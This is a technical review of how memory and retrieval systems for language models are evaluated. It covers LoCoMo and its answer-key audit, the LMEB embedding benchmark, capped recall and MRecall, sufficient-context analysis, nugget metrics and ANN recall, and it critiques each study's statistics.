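Sun and colleagues measured what the original text adds by removing it.

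| Reader | F1 with source dialogue | F1 without it | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 54.3 | 49.0 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4o | 50.2 | 45.6 | 4.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 57.0 | 43.8 | 13.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 49.7 | 44.1 | 5.6 |

Both versions search the same facts, and the dialogue comes in only after the search. A retrieval score based on source turns would therefore be the same for both, although their answer scores differ by 5 to 13 points. Including the source text makes the reader's input longer. TriMem's reader receives about 1,200 tokens per question and SimpleMem's about 600, but both are small next to the whole conversation.

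KITE instead uses a keyword search to recover rare names and numbers that rewritten entries can leave out. Without this search, its accuracy on LoCoMo fell from 93.5% to 89.5%.

### Did the detail survive storage?

A system can also fail before any search takes place, if the language model drops a detail when it writes the memory. No retriever can find what the store doesn't hold. Sun and colleagues tested for this by taking the words of each reference answer, without common words such as "the", and counting how many appear anywhere in the store:

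Coverage = (answer words found in the store) / (all answer words).

They computed this for both the raw dialogue and the extracted facts. The facts lost 14.5% more of the answer words than the dialogue did. In one case, the extracted fact left out the word "trans", which the speaker had used.

This check takes little compute and needs no evidence labels or judge. But it can give false credit and miss correct answers, just as answer-string matching does on Natural Questions. For example, if the dialogue says "Stamford" and the reference answer is "Connecticut", even the raw text doesn't cover the answer. Comparing the figures for the dialogue and the facts is more reliable than using either alone, because words that never appeared in the conversation are missing from both.

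Sun and colleagues then tested reading, leaving out the questions on which retrieval had failed. The reader did much worse on questions with several gold turns than on questions with one. They conclude that models struggle to combine scattered facts even when the search has found them.

The test doesn't establish this, because "found" here means Hit@5, so a question with three gold turns stays in the sample even if the search covered only one. If a search finds each turn independently 80% of the time, nearly half of the three-turn questions that pass the filter lack some of their evidence, so some of the apparent reading errors are probably search errors. Filtering by All-Recall would separate the two, although on LoCoMo it would also remove questions whose labels include more turns than the answer needs.

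Together, though, the three tests check the right things in the right order: whether the store kept the detail, whether the search found it, and whether the reader used it. KITE's developers cite another 2026 paper, *MemTrace*, that also distinguishes whether the source evidence is reachable from whether the model used it. A developer can't tell from a single recall score which of these stages to fix.

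### The same store and the same number of tokens

The KITE evaluation avoids much of the coverage problem by comparing search methods over the same store. Every method can earn the credit given to an over-broad memory, so the comparison in the table above is fairly safe. This approach can't be used to compare two systems that write their own memories.

Giving each system the same number of tokens doesn't help much, either. It worked well on LongMemEval, where the alternatives were whole sessions and single rounds of the original text. With rewritten memories, it can favour the system whose memories are vaguest. The summary that covers 20 turns of James's session takes about 15 words, which is less than five ordinary turns take. A system that stores such summaries can return more of them within the limit and so cover more of the conversation.

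In another experiment, KITE's developers changed how the system creates the topics under which it files memories. The number of tokens varied a little.

| How the system creates topics | Recall | Tokens for the reader | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list of 12 topics | 94.2% | 2,100 | 91.0% |
| Adds new topics at once | 78.3% | 1,500 | 87.9% |
| Adds new topics after they recur | 82.7% | 1,600 | 91.7% |
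| The same, and merges duplicate topics (KITE) | 87.4% | 1,600 | 93.5% |

The fixed list has the highest Recall by almost seven points but not the highest accuracy. It has so few topics that each one holds many memories, so a lookup returns more of the gold turns but also more irrelevant text. Recall and accuracy rise together among the three versions with about the same number of tokens, so Recall is a useful guide here as long as the reader receives similar amounts of text.

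### An audit of the answer key

*We audited LoCoMo* (Penfield Labs, 2026) reports 99 errors in the reference answers to the 1,540 questions, or 6.4%. Penfield Labs has published the full list of errors and its scripts. For comparison, it cites an earlier study that found an average of 3.3% of labels were wrong in ten major machine-learning benchmarks.

Some answers contain facts that aren't in the conversation. One reference answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker says only "this beauty", and the photo's caption describes a red sports car. The car's model appears only in the search phrase that annotators used to find the photo, and memory systems are never given that phrase. Some dates are also wrong. In one case, someone speaking on a Thursday refers to "last Saturday", and the answer key gives the Sunday. In 24 questions, the key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker.

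Penfield Labs also tested GPT-4o-mini, the model that published evaluations often use to judge whether an answer agrees with the reference. Penfield Labs wrote a deliberately wrong answer to every question and submitted it with the prompts that those evaluations use. The judge caught about 89% of the wrong answers that contained a specific error, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted 63% of the vague ones that were on the right topic.

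That weakness also matters when a language model judges whether a retrieved memory contains the gold evidence, as in *MemCog*. This method removes the need to trace memories to turns. But the summary about James and his puppy is on the right topic and lacks the one detail that matters, much like the answers the judge wrongly accepted. Judging a memory is a different task from judging an answer, and newer models may do it better, but anyone who uses this method should first test the judge with vague memories.

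Penfield Labs counted 99 questions with wrong answers in the key. A perfect system would be marked wrong on those, so it would score about 93.6%, with 1,441 answers marked correct. KITE's 93.5% is 1,440, one fewer. KITE is unlikely to have made only one mistake on the other questions, so its judge, GPT-4.1-mini, probably accepted some wrong answers, or some correct ones that disagree with the key. KITE's lead over the next best system in its paper, EverMemOS, is 0.4 points, or about six questions, which is far too small to mean much.

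Penfield Labs' other complaint is that each developer uses different prompts, models and methods of loading the data. The scores for giving the reader model the entire conversation illustrate this. KITE's developers found that GPT-4.1-mini answered 90.9% of questions correctly this way, compared with 64.2% for Mem0, a figure they took from earlier published results. Sun and colleagues used the same reader model and found the opposite, with an F1 of 17.9 for the entire conversation and 35.8 for Mem0. F1 and a judge's verdict measure different things, but that alone is unlikely to explain the reversal.

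The audit's 6.4% error rate applies to the answers, not to the evidence labels, which can be right even when the answer is wrong. For the Ferrari question, a search that finds "this beauty" has found all the relevant evidence in the conversation and should get credit, even though the reader can't give the expected answer. The coverage test would flag this question because none of the answer's words appear even in the raw dialogue. The date errors don't affect the evidence either.

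The 24 questions with the wrong speaker could affect retrieval scores. A system that filters memories by speaker may search the wrong person's memories and miss the gold turn. KITE's conditions, for example, include the speaker. Missing the evidence on all 24 questions would lower a system's score by only 1.6 points.

Some evidence labels in the data file itself are also wrong. People who have worked with the file have found identifiers that look incorrect or refer to turns that don't exist. If one of a question's two gold turns doesn't exist, the highest possible Recall is 1/2 and All-Recall is always 0, while Hits can still be 1. A program can find identifiers of nonexistent turns in seconds, but someone has to read the conversation to find those that point to the wrong turn.

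## Twenty-two memory datasets under one protocol: LMEB

LoCoMo and LongMemEval scores are hard to compare partly because each team chooses its own retrieval unit, candidate pool and metric. The Long-horizon Memory Embedding Benchmark (*LMEB*; Zhao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) standardizes these choices for 22 datasets, including those two. The first version, released in March 2026, reports results for 15 embedding models, and an October revision covers 30. LMEB doesn't use a reader model, so its scores measure only retrieval. Zhao and colleagues also develop the KaLM embedding models, which LMEB ranks.

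### One format for four kinds of memory

| Memory type | Datasets | Tasks | Questions | What a system retrieves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic | 2 | 69 | 5,806 | events in a story or a life |
| Dialogue | 6 | 42 | 21,156 | turns, rounds or sessions of a chat |
| Semantic | 8 | 15 | 7,499 | sentences or paragraphs from papers, novels and reports |
| Procedural | 6 | 67 | 124,550 | tool descriptions, past solutions, product records |

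In LMEB, a task is one type of question on one part of a dataset. EPBench, a set of invented events, has nine parts and six question types, so it accounts for 54 of the 193 tasks.

Zhao and colleagues converted every dataset to the same format, with one file for the questions, one for the items to search, and one that lists the gold items for each question. An optional fourth file gives the candidate pool for a question or a conversation. LoCoMo has 5,882 turns across ten conversations in this format, but a system searches only the conversation that a question is about. A random pick is therefore about ten times as likely to be a gold turn as it would be in a search of all ten.

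Some questions also need a date. The answer to "What did we discuss 2 days ago?" depends on when it is asked, so Zhao and colleagues add the time of asking to the text.

LMEB's version of a dataset may differ from others with the same name. For LongMemEval, LMEB has 237,655 items, about 475 per question, which is close to the 500 sessions of the M version. But the items average 243 words, roughly a tenth of the length of a session in either version. LMEB calls them sessions without explaining the difference, so it is safer not to compare its LongMemEval scores with those of Sibyl or Grove.

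### A ceiling on Recall@k

The number of gold items per question varies widely across the 22 datasets.

| Dataset | Retrieval unit | Gold items per question | Highest possible Recall@10 with that many |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covid-QA, MLDR, Gorilla, ReMe, MemGovern | paragraph, tool or past solution | 1.0 | 100% |
| LoCoMo | turn | 1.4 | 100% |
| LongMemEval | session | 1.9 | 100% |
| Proced_mem_bench | record of a completed task | 13.2 | 76% |
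| TMD | turn | 35.7 | 28% |

TMD, a dataset of questions about time, reuses LoCoMo's conversations, but its questions have 25 times as many gold items as LoCoMo's. The difference comes from the kind of question. One turn can answer LoCoMo's question about when Melanie plans to go camping. For TMD's question "What did we chat about on May 8th?", every turn from that day is a gold item, including "Hey Mel! Good to see you!"

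A list of k items can contain at most k gold items, so for a question with g of them,

Recall@k ≤ min(k, g) / g.

With 36 gold items, a perfect search has a Recall@10 of 10/36, or 28%, and a Recall@5 of 14%. All-Recall@10 is always 0 because ten results cannot include all 36 items.

The highest possible Recall@10 on a dataset depends on how its gold items are spread across questions, which the average count doesn't show. If half the questions had 2 gold items and half had 69, the average would be about the same as TMD's, but the maximum Recall@10 would be 57%.

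### Capped recall and MRecall@k

*BEIR* (Thakur, Reimers and colleagues, 2021), a collection of 18 retrieval datasets, corrects for the ceiling by changing the denominator:

Capped Recall@k = h / min(k, g),

where h is again the number of gold items in the top k. The example in the paper is a question with 500 relevant documents, for which ordinary Recall@100 cannot exceed 0.2. Capped recall can reach 1. It always equals the larger of Recall@k and Precision@k, so on questions with more than k gold items it is simply precision.

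Min, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *Joint Passage Ranking for Diverse Multi-Answer Retrieval*, proposed a stricter score for questions with several correct answers, such as "What was Eli Whitney's job?" He was an inventor, a farm labourer and a school teacher. If a question has n answers and the top k passages contain a of them,

MRecall@k = 1 if a ≥ min(k, n), otherwise 0.

MRecall requires the search to find every answer, or at least k of them when there are more than k. Min and colleagues added the exception for more than k answers because some questions have over 100, and a system that finds a reasonable number of them deserves credit. MRecall is roughly an all-or-nothing version of capped recall, as All-Recall is of Recall, but it counts distinct answers, so a search that returns the inventor passage three times has found only one.

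Suppose the chat on May 8th had 18 turns, all gold, and a search returns 5 of them in its first five results, 8 in its first ten and 14 in its first twenty. For MRecall, each turn counts as one answer.

| k | Gold turns found | Ceiling on Recall | Recall | Capped recall | MRecall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 20 | 14 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0 |

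Recall rises with k and can never fall. The two corrected scores fall because a longer list raises the number of items they require. MRecall also fell in practice for the system that Min and colleagues built, from 50.6% at k = 5 to 48.9% at k = 10 on WebQSP test questions with more than one answer. WebQSP has a median of 2 answers per question but an average of 12.4.

The corrections are fair to the search system, which can't fit 18 turns into five places, but they are a poor measure of whether the reader has enough information. If the system retrieves five of the 18 turns, capped recall is perfect, yet a summary of the day's chat would still leave out most of it. For a question like this, increasing k is a better remedy than changing the denominator.

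### Which recall LMEB reports

The March version of the LMEB paper defines its R@10 columns as capped recall, and the scores fit that definition. On TMD, EmbeddingGemma-300M had an R@10 of 35.7% and an NDCG@10 of 33.9% when it received only the question. If a question has 36 gold turns and a search places four of them in its top ten, capped recall is 0.4 and ordinary recall is only 0.11, while NDCG@10 is between 0.27 and 0.56, depending on the positions of the four turns. If R@10 were ordinary recall, it should therefore be well below NDCG@10 on TMD, but it is slightly higher.

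The project's web page, KaLM-Embedding's *LMEB*, labels the same figures "Recall@10" and doesn't mention the cap. The cap makes little difference on most datasets, because few of their questions are likely to have more than ten gold items, but it could change the score severalfold on TMD and Proced_mem_bench.

The October revision reports only NDCG@10, which has always been LMEB's main metric. NDCG needs no cap because its ideal ranking contains only as many gold items as fit in the top k, so a perfect search scores 1 however many gold items there are.

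### Two averages, two winners

LMEB reports two averages. One gives each of the 22 datasets equal weight. The other averages the datasets within each of the four memory types, then averages the four results. Two of the models rank in opposite order under the two averages. These are their NDCG@10 scores from the March version, on a scale of 0 to 100, when they received only the question.

| | Weight, by dataset | Weight, by type | Qwen3-Embedding-8B | KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3 |
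|---|---|---|---|---|
| Episodic | 9% | 25% | 61.03 | 67.01 |
| Dialogue | 27% | 25% | 48.99 | 50.89 |
| Semantic | 36% | 25% | 55.47 | 47.81 |
| Procedural | 27% | 25% | 57.00 | 60.70 |
| **Average over datasets** | | | **54.63** | 53.91 |
| **Average over types** | | | 55.62 | **56.60** |

Qwen3-Embedding-8B is much better on semantic memory, which has eight datasets, while KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3 is better on the other three types. Averaging over types nearly triples the weight of episodic memory, which has only two datasets. KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3 leads by almost ten points on one of them, EPBench, which adds 1.2 points to its average over types. It leads that average by 1.0 point, so without its advantage on this synthetic dataset it would be behind on both averages.

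Other averages would be more lopsided. MemGovern, a collection of past software fixes, has 76% of LMEB's questions, so an average over questions would mostly measure how well a model finds bug fixes. An average over tasks would give EPBench and MemGovern together more than half the weight.

The choice of average only affects the ranking of models with close scores. Among the 15 models in the March results without instructions, three neighbouring pairs swap places and the top three stay the same. For choosing a chat assistant's model, the dialogue scores are a better guide than either average, although different dialogue datasets can rank models differently. KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3 leads Qwen3-Embedding-8B by 5.3 points on LongMemEval and trails it by 3.7 on LoCoMo.

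The project's web page numbers the models from 1 to 15 by size, not score, which can also mislead a quick reader. KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3 is number 1, and NV-Embed-v2, which has the highest averages in the table, is number 4.

### Instructions, reordering and search agents

Zhao and colleagues also tested each model with a short instruction before the question, such as "Given a query, retrieve documents that answer the query". The instruction affected the ranking far more than the averaging did. The model bge-multilingual-gemma2 rose from last place to first as its average over datasets increased from 45.10 to 61.41. The average for bge-large-en-v1.5, from the same family, fell from 53.02 to 42.17.

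With instructions, KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3 beats Qwen3-Embedding-8B by four to five points on both averages. The order of NV-Embed-v2 and KaLM-Embedding-Gemma3 now depends on the average instead. NV-Embed-v2 leads by 60.25 to 60.10 over datasets but trails by 61.46 to 62.11 over types.

The October revision adds 13 reordering models, which rescore the first 100 results of a small embedding model, KaLM-Embedding-V2.5. All of them raised its average score, but not its score on every dataset. Qwen3-Reranker-4B raised NDCG@10 on TMD from 16.8 to 58.8 but lowered it on LongMemEval from 75.2 to 53.7.

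Zhao and colleagues also let a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, search LoCoMo by writing its own keyword commands for up to 12 or 16 turns.

| Search method | Single-hop NDCG@10 | Multi-hop NDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| KaLM-Embedding-V2.5 | 50.9 | 36.3 |
| The same, with Lychee-Reranker-Nano | 71.0 | 50.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash with keyword search | 75.9 | 58.5 |

The agent did best but used an average of 80,300 tokens for each single-hop question and 208,600 for each multi-hop one. Sun and colleagues needed about 17,000 tokens to give a model an entire LoCoMo conversation. The agent probably used many of its tokens rereading its own earlier steps, but for conversations of this length, it would take fewer tokens to skip the search and give the model the whole conversation.

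### Does skill at passage retrieval carry over?

Developers often choose an embedding model by its score on the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), whose retrieval part is mostly ordinary passage search. In March, Zhao and colleagues compared 15 models' scores on that part with their LMEB scores and found almost no correlation (Pearson's r = −0.115). They concluded that the two benchmarks are "orthogonal", meaning that they measure unrelated abilities.

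| LMEB scores | Correlation with MTEB, 15 models |
|---|---|
| All datasets | −0.115 |
| Dialogue | −0.496 |
| Semantic | 0.103 |
| Procedural | 0.291 |

Fifteen models are too few to support that conclusion. With 15 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of −0.115 runs from about −0.59 to 0.42. Even the dialogue correlation, which suggests that better passage retrievers are worse at finding chat turns, falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

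The overall correlation changes sign in the October revision, which covers 30 models. It is now 0.267 (p = 0.15), with a plausible range of about −0.10 to 0.57. For procedural memory the correlation is 0.537, which is unlikely to be due to chance. These ranges are too narrow because they treat the models as independent, when many come from the same few families.

The models' LMEB scores are also close together, with 11 of the 15 in the March comparison averaging between 53.0 and 56.1. With scores this close, small differences due to a dataset or an instruction can decide the models' order, and the correlation will be low even if both benchmarks measure similar skills. Zhao and colleagues used the results without instructions for the three models that did better that way. That is reasonable, but bge-multilingual-gemma2 shows how far a model can move if a developer chooses differently.

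The eight semantic datasets are the best test of whether memory explains why MTEB scores predict LMEB scores poorly, because they are close to ordinary passage retrieval. One of them, SciFact, is also in BEIR. If the cause were that chat histories are fragmented and depend on time, MTEB scores should still have predicted the semantic scores well, but the correlation was only 0.103. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the narrower pools in LMEB, where a system searches within one document or setting instead of a large open collection. They may be right, but then the low correlation would be partly an effect of pool size and not of memory.

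The evidence suggests that a high MTEB score is not enough reason to choose a model for a memory system. In the March results without instructions, the 307-million-parameter EmbeddingGemma beat Qwen3-Embedding-8B, which is about 26 times as large, on episodic memory, dialogue memory and both overall averages.

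## Do retrieval scores predict correct answers? Five studies

A retrieval score helps the developer of a question-answering system only if systems that score higher also answer better. Five studies from 2024 to 2026 that bear on this link report results ranging from a strong link to almost none. Measuring answer accuracy separately for successful and failed searches helps explain why the results differ.

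### Accuracy with and without full evidence

Suppose a system answers 200 questions and its All-Recall@5 is 60%, so the search found every gold item for 120 of them. The reader answers 102 of those 120 correctly (85%) and 24 of the other 80 (30%). That makes 126 correct answers, or 63%. In general, if S is All-Recall@k,

Accuracy = S × (accuracy with full evidence) + (1 − S) × (accuracy without it).

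Overall accuracy here is 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.4 × 0.30 = 0.63. Of the 37 points of error, 9 come from questions where the search found all the evidence and 28 from questions where it did not.

If a better search raised All-Recall to 80% and the two accuracies stayed the same, overall accuracy would be 74%. The 20-point gain in All-Recall would add only 11 points of overall accuracy because the two accuracies are 55 points apart. If the questions were about famous people and the reader got 75% right even without full evidence, the same improvement in search would raise overall accuracy from 81% to 83%.

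This is only an estimate, because the two accuracies rarely stay the same. Questions that need a better search to find all their evidence are often harder to answer too. Raising k can also make the reader less accurate, as it did for some models on LongMemEval.

### Is the retrieved text enough?

All-Recall depends on the accuracy of its gold labels. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, asked instead whether the retrieved text contains enough information for a definite answer. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, illustrate this with a question about which laboratory's room 404 supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining what a 404 error is would be relevant but insufficient, while one that places the room at CERN would be sufficient.

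A text is sufficient under the formal definition if it supports some plausible answer, even one that differs from the benchmark's. An outdated web page can therefore be sufficient and still lead to a wrong answer. Developers can apply the definition to live questions because it doesn't require a reference answer.

Joren and colleagues had people label 115 deliberately difficult pairs of questions and texts by whether the text was sufficient to answer the question, then tested automatic methods against those labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example in its prompt, matched the human labels on 93% of the pairs. Searching the text for the answer string matched them on 81%. Of the texts that contained the string, 13% were insufficient, and 24% of the sufficient texts did not contain it.

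The table applies the split to their results for GPT-4o, with sufficiency instead of All-Recall. People judged sufficiency for the first row and Gemini for the others. The last two columns can be calculated from the other three.

| Questions | Text sufficient | Accuracy if sufficient | Accuracy if not | Overall accuracy | Gain if 10% more questions had sufficient text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 115 difficult questions | 54.8% | 82.5% | 23.1% | 55.7% | 5.9 points |
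| FreshQA | 77.4% | 89.1% | 44.1% | 78.9% | 4.5 points |
| MuSiQue | 44.6% | 83.4% | 61.4% | 71.2% | 2.2 points |
| HotpotQA | about 44% | 71.9% | 59.5% | about 65% | 1.2 points |

The benefit of better retrieval differs almost fivefold between the first and last rows, although the reader model is the same. On HotpotQA, GPT-4o does nearly as well without sufficient text to answer the question as with it.

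Joren and colleagues examined why models answered correctly when the text was insufficient. Often the model had already learned the answer. Sometimes it could guess, as with yes-or-no questions, or fill a gap in the text. One question was who first voiced the character whose series includes the video game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The text includes the fact that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse but not that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series, which is easy to infer.

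Some texts that Gemini rated insufficient were probably enough for a reader that can make obvious inferences. Each MuSiQue question comes with 20 passages that include all the gold ones, so All-Recall was about 100%, but Gemini rated the text insufficient for 55% of the questions. GPT-4o answered 61% of those questions correctly.

Insufficient text can also hurt performance. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma 2 27B, an open model, answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no text and 66.1% with insufficient text. The second figure covers only questions whose text was insufficient. Those questions may be harder, so the text may not have caused the whole increase. On RedQA, incomplete evidence instead led GPT-5 Mini to decline questions it could have answered.

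Joren and colleagues tested models from 2024. Newer models probably make fewer reading errors and know more, which would change both accuracies in the split.

### Accuracy after a complete search

*Practical RAG Evaluation* defines Acc|Hit@K as the share of correct answers among questions whose whole gold set is in the top K. This score measures the reader separately from the search, but the paper reports no values for it and leaves a full test of answers to future work.

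Its retrieval tests used 50 real questions, mostly in French, about a collection of scientific papers. A language model graded passages from 1 to 5 for usefulness, and those graded 4 or 5 formed the gold set. The median question had 10 gold passages and the average was 17.7. A question with more than 10 gold passages can never count as a hit at a cutoff of 10, so Acc|Hit@10 would describe only questions with 10 or fewer. These are likely to be narrow factual questions, which are also easier to answer.

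The paper's main score, RA-nWG@K, adds up the weights of the K retrieved passages and divides by the highest total that any K passages could have. A passage graded 5 has a weight of 1. If a question has n₅ passages graded 5 and n₄ graded 4, each 4 has a weight of 0.5 × n₅ / n₄, up to a maximum of 1. With two passages graded 5 and eight graded 4, each 4 has a weight of 0.125, so it takes all eight to make up for missing one 5.

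Adding a reordering model raised this score at K = 10 from 0.566 to 0.804 and raised a capped recall over the gold passages from 0.592 to 0.835. Both scores come from the same grades, so they would probably rise together whether or not the answers improved. *Practical RAG Evaluation* nevertheless treats their agreement as a sign that they predict outcomes.

In the human-labelled test by Joren and colleagues, five models each answered between 71% and 86% of questions correctly when the text was sufficient to answer them. These accuracies are close to the RedQA figures for questions the reader couldn't answer unaided, and the share of reading errors is similar to that on LongMemEval.

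### Counting nuggets

Some questions call for a report, and accuracy is a poor measure here because a report can be correct but incomplete. Evaluators often list the separate facts, called nuggets, that a complete report should include. Samuel, Yates and colleagues (2026) tested in *Beyond Relevance* whether retrieving more nuggets leads to reports that contain more of them.

They used three nugget-based retrieval metrics. The first is a version of NDCG that credits only documents containing a nugget and doesn't penalize repeated nuggets. The second, subtopic recall, is the fraction of a question's nuggets that appear anywhere in the top k documents, the same idea as RedQA's Coverage. The third, α-nDCG, gives less credit for a nugget each time it reappears, usually half as much as the time before.

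Suppose a report needs nuggets A, B, C and D, and each relevant document contains one. One search returns three documents that all contain A. Another returns three documents, one containing A, one containing B and one containing C.

| Metric at k = 3 | A, A, A | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| NDCG, scoring relevance only | 1 | 1 |
| Subtopic recall | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| α-nDCG | 0.68 | 1 |

Ordinary NDCG gives both searches the same score because every document is relevant. The first search's α-DCG is 1 + 0.5 × 0.63 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 1.44. The second's is 2.13, the highest possible with three such documents.

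The main tests came from TREC. In NeuCLIR 2024, systems write reports on 19 detailed topics, using over 10 million news articles in Chinese, Persian and Russian. RAG 2024 has 55 shorter questions, such as why trade-offs matter to a business. Samuel and colleagues built 15 retrievers by pairing each of five search methods with one of two reordering models or with none. They connected each retriever to several report-writing pipelines that used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. A language model measured nugget coverage, the share of nuggets that a report stated and supported with a citation to a document containing them.

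The table shows Pearson correlations with nugget coverage on NeuCLIR. The "by topic" figures compare individual reports, and the "by retriever" figures compare averages for the 15 retrievers.

| Pipeline | α-nDCG, by topic | Relevance NDCG, by topic | α-nDCG, by retriever | Relevance NDCG, by retriever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Researcher, one query | 0.56 | 0.14 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
| GPT-Researcher, three queries | 0.35 | −0.01 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
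| Bullet List, ten queries | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.46 | 0.17 |
| LangGraph, repeated searches | 0.33 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

For individual topics, α-nDCG is clearly the better predictor. Samuel and colleagues conclude that nugget metrics are also better for choosing a retriever, but the NeuCLIR evidence for that is weaker. With GPT-Researcher, relevance NDCG predicts the retrievers' results as well as α-nDCG does. The two metrics also predict retrievers' results about equally well on RAG 2024, where one good document often answers the question. With only 15 retrievers, a correlation below about 0.51 could easily be due to chance, and every α-nDCG figure in the by-retriever column except the first is below that.

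The link between retrieval scores and answer quality weakens as a pipeline does more of its own searching. LangGraph looks for gaps in what it has found and writes new queries to fill them, so its results depend heavily on those queries. It reached its highest nugget coverage, 0.574, with BM25 plus a reordering model. A combination of three search methods with the same reordering model had a much higher α-nDCG (0.653 against 0.510) but tied for LangGraph's lowest coverage, 0.490.

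Extra searching can make up for a weak retriever, but it doesn't always produce the best system. With plain BM25, LangGraph covered 49.0% of the nuggets and GPT-Researcher with one query covered 44.9%. Bullet List, which writes ten queries at the start and doesn't search again, covered 57.0%.

At least one result looks like a failed run. On RAG 2024, GPT-Researcher with three queries had a nugget coverage of 0.263 with one retriever and between 0.512 and 0.620 with the other 14. One outlier among 15 points can change a correlation considerably.

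Samuel and colleagues also tested articles written from videos, using ten retrievers. Better retrieval went with fewer factual errors (a correlation of 0.65 for α-nDCG) but lower coverage (−0.58). They suggest that the model already knew about the events, which were major news between 2015 and 2023, and used the videos mostly to check facts. They count these results as support for the link between retrieval and answers, but the coverage result is evidence against it. That result may mean little, though, because coverage varied only between 86.6% and 90.9%.

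The nugget labels for RAG 2024 also have a weakness, because a Llama model decided which documents contained which nuggets, and models from the same family wrote the reports. The labels had a precision of 69% and a recall of 90% when compared with human relevance judgements.

### When nobody knows how many documents are relevant

Nugget metrics, like recall, need a list of everything worth finding. Schwartz and colleagues looked for a measure that works without one. They started from F, a standard combination of precision and recall. With h relevant documents in the top k and g relevant documents in total,

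F = h / (αk + (1 − α)g).

If α is 0, F is Recall@k, and if α is 1, it is Precision@k. (This α is unrelated to the one in α-nDCG.) One way to avoid needing g is to replace it with the number of relevant documents in the top 2k, which gives an estimated F. Their own proposal, T, drops g altogether:

T = (1 − α)h − α(k − h)/k.

The first part of T increases with each relevant document, and the second subtracts a penalty for the share of irrelevant ones. Suppose a question has four relevant documents, and a search returns three in its top 5 results and all four in its top 10. With α at 0.5, F falls from 0.67 at the top 5 to 0.57 at the top 10, while T rises from 1.3 to 1.7. T rises because the reward for the extra relevant document is larger than the added penalty for the four extra irrelevant ones.

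T contains a raw count, so a question with 15 relevant documents can score far higher than one with two. T is therefore better for comparing systems on the same questions than for comparing different questions. A person or a language model still has to judge whether each retrieved document is relevant.

Schwartz and colleagues tested the measures on questions from MS MARCO, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and arXiv. Each question had 2 to 15 relevant documents and a pool of at most 100. For each question, GPT-4o-mini wrote an "ideal" answer from all the relevant documents and another from the top k documents retrieved by one of four small embedding models. It then rated the second answer from 1 to 5 by how much of the ideal answer's information it included. On 96 answers that the three researchers also rated, GPT-4o-mini's ratings agreed with theirs about as well as their ratings agreed with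 each other.

The table gives the highest rank correlation (Spearman) between these ratings and any of F, T and NDCG, for one of the embedding models.

| Dataset | k less than g | k 1 to 2 times g | k 3 to 4 times g | k at least 7 times g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.49 |
| HotpotQA | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| MS MARCO | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Natural Questions | not tested | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.30 |

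Across all four embedding models, the correlations range from 0.22 to 0.60. The decline on MS MARCO and Natural Questions is probably a ceiling effect. When k is many times g, most searches have found everything relevant, so their scores differ little.

T did about as well as F overall, though it was better on many arXiv and HotpotQA comparisons and worse on MS MARCO. NDCG was usually worse than both. But Schwartz and colleagues tried 702 values of α for F and T and kept the one with the highest correlation for each group of questions. NDCG has no such setting, so the comparison favours F and T. A developer who has to choose α in advance should expect weaker correlations.

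### Recall against an exact search

Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis (2026), in *ANN Search*, report that answers hardly change as Recall@10 falls from 1.0 to 0.4. Comparing a question's vector with every vector in a large collection is slow, so most systems use approximate nearest neighbour (ANN) search, which checks only some of them. In ANN research, Recall@k is the share of the k nearest items found by exact search that the approximate search also returns, whether or not those items contain gold evidence.

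ANN recall can fall while gold recall rises. Suppose the only gold passage is the 14th nearest to the question. An exact search for ten passages has an ANN recall of 1.0 and a gold recall of 0. An approximate search that misses one of the ten and returns the 14th instead has an ANN recall of 0.9 and a gold recall of 1.0.

Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis lowered the recall artificially, because the approximate method they used normally has a recall close to 1. For a recall of 0.4, they replaced six of the ten nearest passages with the 11th to 16th nearest. Llama 3.1 8B then answered questions from each set of ten passages, on five datasets with 117 to 292 questions each. They compared its answers with human-written answers on three of the datasets, and with the answers it gave using the exact search results on the other two, SciFact and NFCorpus.

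| Dataset | Similarity to the reference answer (0 to 1) | Language model's grade (1 to 10) |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.52–0.55 | 9.13–9.19 |
| MS MARCO | 0.51–0.53 | 8.95–9.01 |
| PubMedQA | 0.75–0.76 | 8.66–8.73 |
| SciFact | 0.80–0.83 | 8.80–8.92 |
| NFCorpus | 0.76–0.81 | 8.71–8.83 |

Each range covers all seven recall levels, and the grades vary by about a tenth of a point. The replacement passages were nearly as close to the question as the originals, so they probably contained similar information. The paper does not specify which of the ten passages were replaced. If the nearest ones always stayed, the reader had the best evidence at every recall level.

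The grades are also suspiciously high. An 8-billion-parameter model averages over 9 out of 10 on HotpotQA, where GPT-4o answered about 65% of questions correctly in Joren and colleagues' tests. The set-ups differ, but a lenient grader would hide any damage from worse retrieval. Dimitropoulos and Mamoulis also didn't test the model without passages, so the results don't show whether it needed them.

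They propose replacing recall with 1/Ratio@k, which compares how far the returned items and the true nearest ones are from the question. If the two nearest passages are at distances of 0.50 and 0.52, and the search returns passages at 0.50 and 0.55, recall is 1/2 but 1/Ratio is 0.97. In the RAG tests, 1/Ratio never fell below 0.93, so it matched the flat answer scores much better than recall did. But a constant score of 1 would have matched them about as well. None of the searches tested was bad enough to harm the answers, so the tests can't show whether 1/Ratio would detect one that was.

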